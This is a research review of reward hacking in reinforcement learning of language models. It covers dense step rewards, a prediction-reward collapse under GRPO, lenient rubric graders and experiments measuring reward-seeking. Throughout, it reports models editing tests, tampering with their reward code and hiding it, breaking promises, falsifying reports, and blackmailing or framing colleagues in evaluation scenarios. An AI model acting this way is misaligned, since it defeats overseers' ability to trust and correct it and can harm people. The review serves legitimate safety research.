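*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes step scores from programs that can solve the task instead of learning them. For Sokoban, a search finds the shortest solutions from the current position. For Sudoku, the program combines the known solution with the puzzle's constraints. For Minesweeper, it calculates from the visible board how likely each cell is to hide a mine. An action earns 1 if it is one of the program's choices, 0 if it is legal but not one of them, and −1 if it is illegal or, in Sudoku, wrong.

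They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on each game and measured how often it succeeded without the solver's help:

| Game | Before training | Outcome reward, GRPO | Solver's step scores | Solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

An agent could have exploited these scores if training had summed them. In Sokoban, a player who steps off the shortest path and back on earns 0 and then 1. The player can repeat this for as long as the game lasts, much like the agent that shuttled beside the goal in the corridor. Yuan and colleagues prevent this by setting the discount factor to zero and comparing four candidate actions from the same position. Stepping away then scores worse than stepping forward, because the later point for stepping back doesn't count towards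 it.

Their results also depended on accurate scores. When they swapped the scores of 1 and 0 at random for 20 per cent of legal actions, success in Sokoban fell from 28.4 to 14.6 per cent. When they swapped 40 per cent, success was 16.8 per cent, so the harm did not grow steadily with the error rate.

The gains in the table can't all be credited to dense rewards, because the solver also steers the agent through better positions during training: after scoring the four candidates, the method plays one of the best. Yuan and colleagues matched the number of responses at the first decision but not the total computation. The variation they report comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

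Few real tasks have a solver. For customer-service tasks that require tool use, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model instead, and rewarded actions that matched the stronger model's. Training with these rewards raised success on unseen airline tasks from 26.1 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for outcome rewards. On telecoms tasks, which were not part of the training, average success rose only from 20.2 to 22.5 per cent, and the share of tasks solved in all three trials fell from 7.0 to 4.4 per cent.

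PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, keeps a learned reward model but updates it throughout training based on whether the policy's latest answers were correct. If an exploit earns high scores but leads to wrong answers, those answers become evidence against the scores. Crediting weave-agent's checks according to later verified results follows the same idea. Cui and colleagues reported gains on mathematics and coding, but Cheng and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still rely heavily on answers that a program can check.

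### Agents that made themselves predictable

The clearest collapse in this literature came from a dense reward whose scores were all accurate. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) rewarded language-model agents for predicting what they would observe next. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which the agent earns 10 for completing a task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise.

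Before each observation, the agent predicted where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and the state of any container there. A simple program compared this with the actual observation and gave the prediction a score Φ between 0 and 1. The dense reward was the change in that score from one step to the next, times a weight λ of 0.1:

r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

This looks like potential-based shaping. The intermediate scores cancel, so a whole episode of predictions can never change the return by more than 0.1, against 10 for success. (The shaping theorem itself doesn't apply, because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions.)

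Wang trained agents of three sizes. The peaks below come from checks on 32 games during training, and the final columns from 140 games afterwards:

| Parameters | Early peak | First check with no success | Final success | Final success without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | none | step 30 | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | step 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | step 65 | 0.0% | 45.0% |

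By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed almost nothing. The two larger agents at first did better than comparable agents without the prediction reward, then lost everything they had learned. Wang had predicted that the largest would last longest, but it failed before the middle one, perhaps because it also learned to be predictable faster.

The title refers to an old puzzle: if the brain tries to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't people go and sit in a dark room? These agents did roughly that. Theirs is the opposite failure to that of the curious agents, which earned reward for what they could not predict and were distracted by a noisy television.

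#### How a tiny reward became a large one

The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail the task and have dense scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.118, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the designer multiplies the scores by a weight λ, the weight appears above and below the line and cancels:

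(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

Here sᵢ is the dense score of attempt i, s̄ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation of the four scores. Without the division, the weight has its intended effect:

| Dense score of a failed attempt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, with division | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| λ = 0.01, with division | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| λ = 0.1, mean subtracted only | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
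| λ = 0.01, mean subtracted only | −0.015 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

A single success among four attempts had an advantage of 1.73. With the division, the most predictable of four failures gets 1.34, so training reinforces it nearly as strongly as a success. If one of the four attempts succeeds, predicting well adds almost nothing to a failure's advantage. With rewards of 10, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the success gets 1.73 and the three failures get between −0.60 and −0.55.

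The danger therefore comes from groups where every attempt fails, which are common when the task reward is sparse. As the agents become more predictable, they succeed less often, so more groups contain only failures and prediction gains still more influence. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups with no success rose to 100 per cent as the success rate fell to zero.

The actual advantages were larger than in the example. Wang's software pooled every step of the four attempts, up to 200 steps, before normalizing the rewards. If one step in 200 earned a dense reward of 0.1 and the others earned nothing, its advantage would be about 14. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9, and they were about the same whether λ was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less.

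The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies between the failed attempts. Those attempts also incurred penalties of 0.1 for invalid actions, but agents with the same penalties and no prediction reward never collapsed.

#### Removing the division

Wang then turned off the division and changed nothing else. With the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose from zero to 51.6 per cent:

| Training | Last six checks | 140 games |
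|---|---|---|
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, with division | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, with division, all-failure groups left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |

The agent trained with neither the prediction reward nor the division did at least as well as the rescued agent, so the prediction reward had become harmless but gave no measurable benefit. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, which further supports the explanation.

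In the first version of the study, Wang noted that every final result came from a single run. The revised version reports eleven collapsed runs, which cover a range of model sizes, weights and group sizes and include a second task, a simulated online shop called WebShop. The recovery to 51.6 per cent still comes from one run, although removing the division also restored success on WebShop, from 1.0 to 59.4 per cent. A difference of 50 points is unlikely to be luck, but differences of a few points between the agents that did not collapse mean little.

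Other algorithms fit the pattern. Wang gave the same prediction reward to PPO and to two other methods that, like PPO, don't divide by a group's spread, and none collapsed. Two of the three were also run without the reward, and both did somewhat better that way. A method that groups attempts differently but keeps the division did collapse. These were also single runs.

The agents also had to be able to influence the reward. When Wang replaced it with random numbers of the same variance, which an agent can't learn to raise, success dropped to 23.4 per cent but never fell to zero. This is what one would expect if noise slows learning without pulling the agent towards anything in particular.

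#### No recovery after the collapse

The direct test for this kind of drift is to remove the dense reward and keep training. Wang came close to this by fading the prediction reward to zero over a run. The agent collapsed during the fade and did not recover in about 30 further steps with almost no prediction reward. In another run, Wang turned off the division 70 steps after the collapse, and the agent still failed every task in the next 11 checks.

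This is a mixed case under the earlier definition. The agents had drifted, since they had abandoned tasks they could once do. But an agent that never succeeds gets no environmental reward, and GRPO can't learn from a group of identical failures. Poor exploration may explain the lack of recovery better than a lasting preference for predictability does.

Timing mattered a great deal. When Wang faded the reward out quickly, before the early good phase ended, the agent finished at 40.1 per cent.

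#### The same signal outside the reward

Wang also trained the agent directly to predict observations, by adjusting its weights to make the text of the correct observation more likely. Prediction was then an extra training objective rather than a reward. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with this objective averaged 59.5 per cent over 140 games, against 44.1 per cent for three runs without it.

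Agents did even better when they were trained on nonsense than on correct observations. One that learned to reproduce random words reached 87.1 per cent, and one that learned observations shuffled between situations reached 81.4. The extra updates therefore seem to have helped in some way unrelated to prediction, and not by improving the agent's knowledge of its surroundings. With 8 billion parameters, training on correct observations reached 85.0 per cent in one run, the study's best result with correct observations, but collapsed to zero in the other two, even though there was no prediction reward. Moving a dense signal out of the reward prevents one kind of failure, but training can still fail in other ways.

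### Models that mark their own answers

A model can also supply its own reward. Intuitor, a method published in 2025, rewards a model for being confident in what it writes. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem several times and rewarded answers that matched the most common one. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed after long enough training.

Suppose a model is rewarded for giving its most common answer to each problem. It answers one problem correctly 60 per cent of the time. On another, it is right 30 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Training pushes accuracy towards 100 per cent on the first problem and towards zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 45 to 50 per cent, although training has only reinforced answers the model already favoured. A much simpler way to maximise the reward is to give the same answer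 to every problem, because the model's answers to each problem then always match.

Early gains from training on a self-generated reward are weak evidence that the reward carries information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO can bring out strong mathematical reasoning in certain models even when the reward has little, no or negative correlation with the right answer. Some of the improvement under a self-generated reward may therefore come from the training process and the model's existing abilities. Testing how much the reward itself contributes requires a comparison run with a meaningless reward.

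Gaming a dense reward doesn't always lead to collapse. In one of Wang's ALFWorld runs, the agent was rewarded for reporting confidence in itself, and it soon reported high confidence every time. GRPO subtracts the mean reward across attempts, so a reward that is the same for every attempt cancels out. In the last six checks, the agent matched its comparison run at 49.5 per cent. Over 140 games it succeeded in 38.6 per cent, against an average of 44.1 per cent for agents without the reward, but that gap is too small to interpret from one run.

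Wang concludes from such cases that, under GRPO's division, a dense reward is generally dangerous as long as it varies between attempts while the task reward doesn't. This rule accounts for every collapse under a prediction reward. It doesn't cover the two 8-billion-parameter runs that collapsed when prediction was an additional training objective, and it predicts smaller effects imperfectly. Wang expected a reward for improvement in prediction to be safe because it should fade once the agent predicts well. But the agent's accuracy levelled off before that point, so the reward kept varying, and the agent ended at 32.1 per cent.

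### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, no program can check the answer. Developers often have a language model grade it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two gets a reward of 0.8.

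A rubric gives partial credit for meeting separate criteria instead of a single verdict, so the model can learn even when no answer is fully right. The reward still isn't dense in time, because a rubric usually scores only the finished answer. Partial credit can similarly lead the model to pursue proxies for a right answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GRPO. Within each field, the runs differed only in the grader. Some used GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 76 to 83 per cent of criteria, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92 per cent.

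Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Field | Grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | 39% | 65% |
| Science | weak | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | strong | 15–21% | no upward trend |
| Science | strong | 19–28% | no upward trend |

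By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of what the weak grader counted as new progress was false. A typical error was to give full credit when only part of a compound criterion was met, such as naming a drug when the rubric also required its dose. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

The model trained with the weak grader also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Its score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward from the weak grader kept rising. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score rose until the end of training.

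That backslide counts as drift here because the model first moved towards good answers and then partly away from them while its reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect it without the panel. They put the rubric into the prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without it. This gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

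#### What a better grader cannot repair

Even an accurate grader can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves things out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it judged by the rubric. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness on the same kind of scale. The reason may be how the rubrics were weighted. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A longer answer meets more of the criteria for including things, and an extra false claim lowers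 its score only slightly.

That explanation rests on correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each setting only once, and the panel consists of language models that may miss the same problems as the graders. The comparison of graders is stronger evidence, because only the grader changed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which the experimenter plants a known bias in the grader and observes how the model learns to exploit it during training.

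### What separates the successes from the failures

Training on dense rewards can fail even when the scores are accurate. A program scored the dark-room agents by comparing their predictions with facts, and the PRM in *Stop Summation* correctly scored the steps that its models learned to avoid. Both failures came from how training used the scores. The weak rubric grader failed in the more familiar way, by giving credit for things that hadn't happened.

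The successful methods combined a signal tied to the task with a training rule that left little to exploit. The solver's scores measured progress towards finishing, and the agent couldn't gain by collecting them repeatedly. PRIME uses new outcomes to correct its step scores. In the *Stop Summation* runs that worked, the model couldn't make up for a bad step by adding more steps.

The studies differ in how firmly they establish a cause:

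| Source | What changed between runs | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Division by the group's spread | The division is necessary for the collapse |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sum or minimum of the same step scores | Summation causes the early collapse |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The grader | A weaker grader leads to more false credit |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reward, sampling and normalisation together | The whole method helps, but not which part |
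| *DeepSeek-R1* | No controlled comparison reported | Engineers met reward hacking in practice |

Yuan and colleagues' method differs from Wang's failed runs in the two ways that seem to matter. Its scores measure progress in the task, and it rescales them across a whole batch instead of within each group. Training on the solver's scores with GRPO's usual division, on puzzles where nearly every attempt fails, would show whether a well-chosen signal is safe without rescaling across the batch.

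## Whether language models come to pursue the grader itself

The models that fooled a weak rubric grader earned credit for things they hadn't done. They weren't necessarily trying to please the grader, and may only have picked up a way of writing that scored well. But if Christiano's objection to Turner is right, a model that understands its training will drift toward whatever assigns the reward, rather than toward the task or a private dense signal.

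Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues made this prediction measurable in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test's scoring program, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

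Reward hacking, by contrast, doesn't require a model to represent a grader. A model may mark every difficult software test as "skip" out of habit. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, stresses that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. An exploit is therefore evidence of reward-seeking only if something else shows that beliefs about the grader produced it.

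### Several motives behind one training record

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that would each lead a model to earn nearly the highest possible reward throughout training. The model might want the highest reward for the current episode, or only the highest return on its current action. It might be an influence-seeker, which wants to influence what the deployed model does and earns reward to avoid being trained away. It might be a schemer, which wants such influence for some long-term purpose. Or it might have no single aim, only various habits and proxies that together score well.

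Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode has the same return and the first two motives lead to the same choices. The choices can differ if training sets the discount factor to zero, as Yuan and colleagues did, because an action's return is then only its own score. Suppose one move scores 1 now and leads to two moves that score 0, while another scores 0 now and leads to two that score 1. A model that wants the best return on its current action takes the first move, while a model that wants the best total over the episode takes the second.

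Redwood Research thinks these motives are plausible because each is a simple goal that works in every training environment. A schemer needs an extra line of reasoning, "seek reward only because it serves my other goal", which might decay because training never exercises it. The argument is theoretical, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

One proposed way to tell reward-seeking models from some others is an "honest test". The developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then decline to release it. An influence-seeker should refuse to avoid being noticed, but so should a model that is motivated only to do its work properly. Acceptance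 would therefore be much more informative than refusal. The model may also disbelieve the offer, and training it to refuse may just teach it to disbelieve.

### Setting the grader against the user

When the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user, so Højmark and colleagues made the two disagree. The obvious way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But some models recognised such prompts as tests, and one followed the user's request because it expected graders to reward that choice.

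The researchers therefore put the information into the model's training data. A language model wrote about 4,600 invented articles, memos and manuals saying that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and as many again saying that users prefer explicit loops. The researchers trained one copy of the tested model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. Both copies then did coding tasks that mentioned neither preference. The documents described only what users prefer and what graders reward, never how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

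The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, user wants f)

Here f is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that favours the user has a negative gap.

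The documents need to cover a second party because models infer preferences they haven't read about. In an earlier version of the experiment, the documents covered only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that reads only about the grader's preferences could likewise infer that users share them, and follow them in order to serve users.

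To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please the user slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

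#### What happened during a production run

They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, although they should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

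A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model needs a certain tool to finish its task, but a supervisor grants the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. This is how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

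| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both columns. It even kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. A fixed proxy such as "finish the task" would have given similar rates in both columns, so this result favours reward-seeking as the explanation. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

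The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing changed the rate little. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty had a very large effect. One explanation is that the run had already taught the model to expect reward for finishing. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and so bring it to mind.

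#### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks where they could edit the tests that scored them, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied the same documents to these models and to the originals. For comprehensions on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

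The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a rote habit of editing them wouldn't make a model prefer comprehensions. So this result is also evidence of reward-seeking, at least for gpt-oss-120b. But training against tests of any kind might account for part of the increase, because the comparison is with the original model, not with one that had the same amount of training on tests it couldn't edit.

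#### How far to trust the measurement

The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short, simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean the recipe failed. Each rate comes from one trained copy. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of each other, but the repeats shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. Training on the documents may also change the model in ways nobody looked for.

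The study can show that a model follows the grader but not why, because the definition deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that use approval to get something else. A model that seeks influence and expects the grader to decide its future would show the same gap as one that simply wants reward.

### Signs that models keep track of the grader

Some evidence doesn't depend on invented documents. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and directed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also collect Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor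 the model's text mentioned grading.

Anthropic changed the internal activity that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, which altered the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model's behaviour depended on its representation of the grader, which is evidence for reward-seeking under the definition. The experiment on "value neurons" included no such intervention.

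METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents seemed mainly driven to understand how the test was scored, which is consistent with reward-seeking but also with any other motive for wanting to pass.

### An aim at reward that researchers planted

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and hide that it was doing so. Four teams of investigators then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

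The researchers first trained the model on documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more errors. These pairs covered 46 of the errors. The researchers removed every example that touched on 5 others, so the model learned about those only from the documents.

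The trained model also exploited the 5 held-out errors, which it had only read about. A set of 46 separate habits wouldn't extend to those errors, so the result suggests that the model learned something more general. The natural candidate is an aim to produce whatever reward models score highly. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an aim, because here the researchers deliberately trained it into the model. It also depended on the kind of training, since models that learned only by imitating high-scoring answers did not exploit the held-out errors.

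A more mundane explanation is that the model learned to do the odd things the documents describe, regardless of how reward models rate them. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that was active both when the model exploited errors and when it read the documents about them, but we would expect this under either explanation. A better test would add a habit that the documents describe as one reward models rate poorly. A model should avoid this habit if it is pursuing reward and adopt it if it is imitating what it read.

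EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* examines a similar question without first instilling reward-seeking in the models. It uses coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checking program. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used held-out ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The Qwen models seem to have learned a skill that they use only when instructed. The GPT-OSS models learned something broader than a habit tied to one exploit, but training could have taught them a proxy such as "look for a weak check", so the result doesn't show whether they pursue a proxy or reward itself.

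### Exploits that spread to other misconduct

Researchers had seen a small version of such spreading two years before they could measure reward-seeking. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes models trained in a series of environments with increasingly serious ways to cheat. At first the models earned reward for echoing a user's political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally they got access to a copy of their own code, including the part that calculated their reward, which no model had been trained to change.

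The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and hid the tampering in 7 of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the models not to flatter users reduced the tampering considerably but didn't end it.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in training and given them a private space to plan. A model that consistently pursued reward and understood the opportunity should have used it far more often than once in 700 trials. The study shows that one kind of cheating can lead to another, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking or any particular proxy as the explanation. The low rate is also an outdated guide to how current models behave. In a 2026 evaluation that Højmark and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model in one of its standard set-ups.

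#### From coding tests to blackmail

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to exploit tests led to a much wider range of misbehavior. Models that learned to exploit faulty tests in the coding environments Anthropic uses for real training went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although no environment had rewarded any of this.

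In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. The prompt described the available exploits, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that learned to exploit the tests did so nearly every time.

The researchers then scored each model's misconduct as the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the tenth, it worked for a trading firm and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The models that had learned to cheat scored clearly higher than models trained on the same problems with sound tests.

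This favours neither of the two predictions. A coding test gives no reward for framing a colleague, and nothing in the scenario suggests that a grader would approve of it. Framing a colleague is not a proxy for reward either, since nothing like it accompanied reward in training. It looks more as if the models learned what sort of system they were and then behaved accordingly elsewhere.

Learning to cheat does not reliably lead to other misconduct, however. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but even the worst runs had average misconduct rates of only about 4 to 6 per cent. These averages can hide large differences between tests. When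 the models instead learned about the exploits from invented documents, one model framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials but disrupted the monitoring system in only 4 per cent.

### The same exploit under different instructions

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could largely prevent the spread by telling the model, in its training instructions, that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to cheat and earns the same reward for doing so.

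In Jose and Stastny's version, the instruction said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with such instructions cheated but scored about as low on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. The exploits and rewards were the same as in training without the instructions, so the reward alone can't determine what a model learns from training. This fits Turner's account, in which the lasting effect of a reward depends on the thoughts that led to it, better than the simple prediction that models come to pursue whatever is rewarded.

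In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained two Qwen models with an added prompt sentence that pointed them towards a loophole, and the models used it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost stopped. This result also favours neither a lasting proxy nor reward-seeking, because the cheating depended on the prompt. A model that sought reward and still recognised the loophole should have kept using it.

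The instruction can even protect useful learning. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model only on answers that wrote the expected test result into the code. Under two of the four instructions they tried, the model still became better at solving problems correctly than it had been before training. But in the UK experiments, a polite instruction to cheat was associated with the highest average rate of misconduct, though Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that low rates and wide error margins make this hard to interpret.

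Jose and Stastny also tried giving the reassurance in advance, by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training environments. The models adopted this view, defended it in debate and judged their own cheating more leniently. But after learning to cheat, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Other documents tied reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models trained on these did express those opinions once they had learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one.

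This matters for the o3 results, which depend on the same kind of document. The coding preferences were new and arbitrary facts, and documents worked as intended for facts of that kind. The promise-breaking rates are less secure, because language models already have strong associations with honesty and cheating. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after training on the documents, whereas Jose and Stastny got their surprising result after a further round of training.

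An experimenter could combine the two methods by training two copies of a model to cheat, only one of them with the reassuring instruction, and measuring the grader gap in both. If the gap grew equally, the instruction would have stopped the misconduct from spreading without making the model less inclined to follow its grader.
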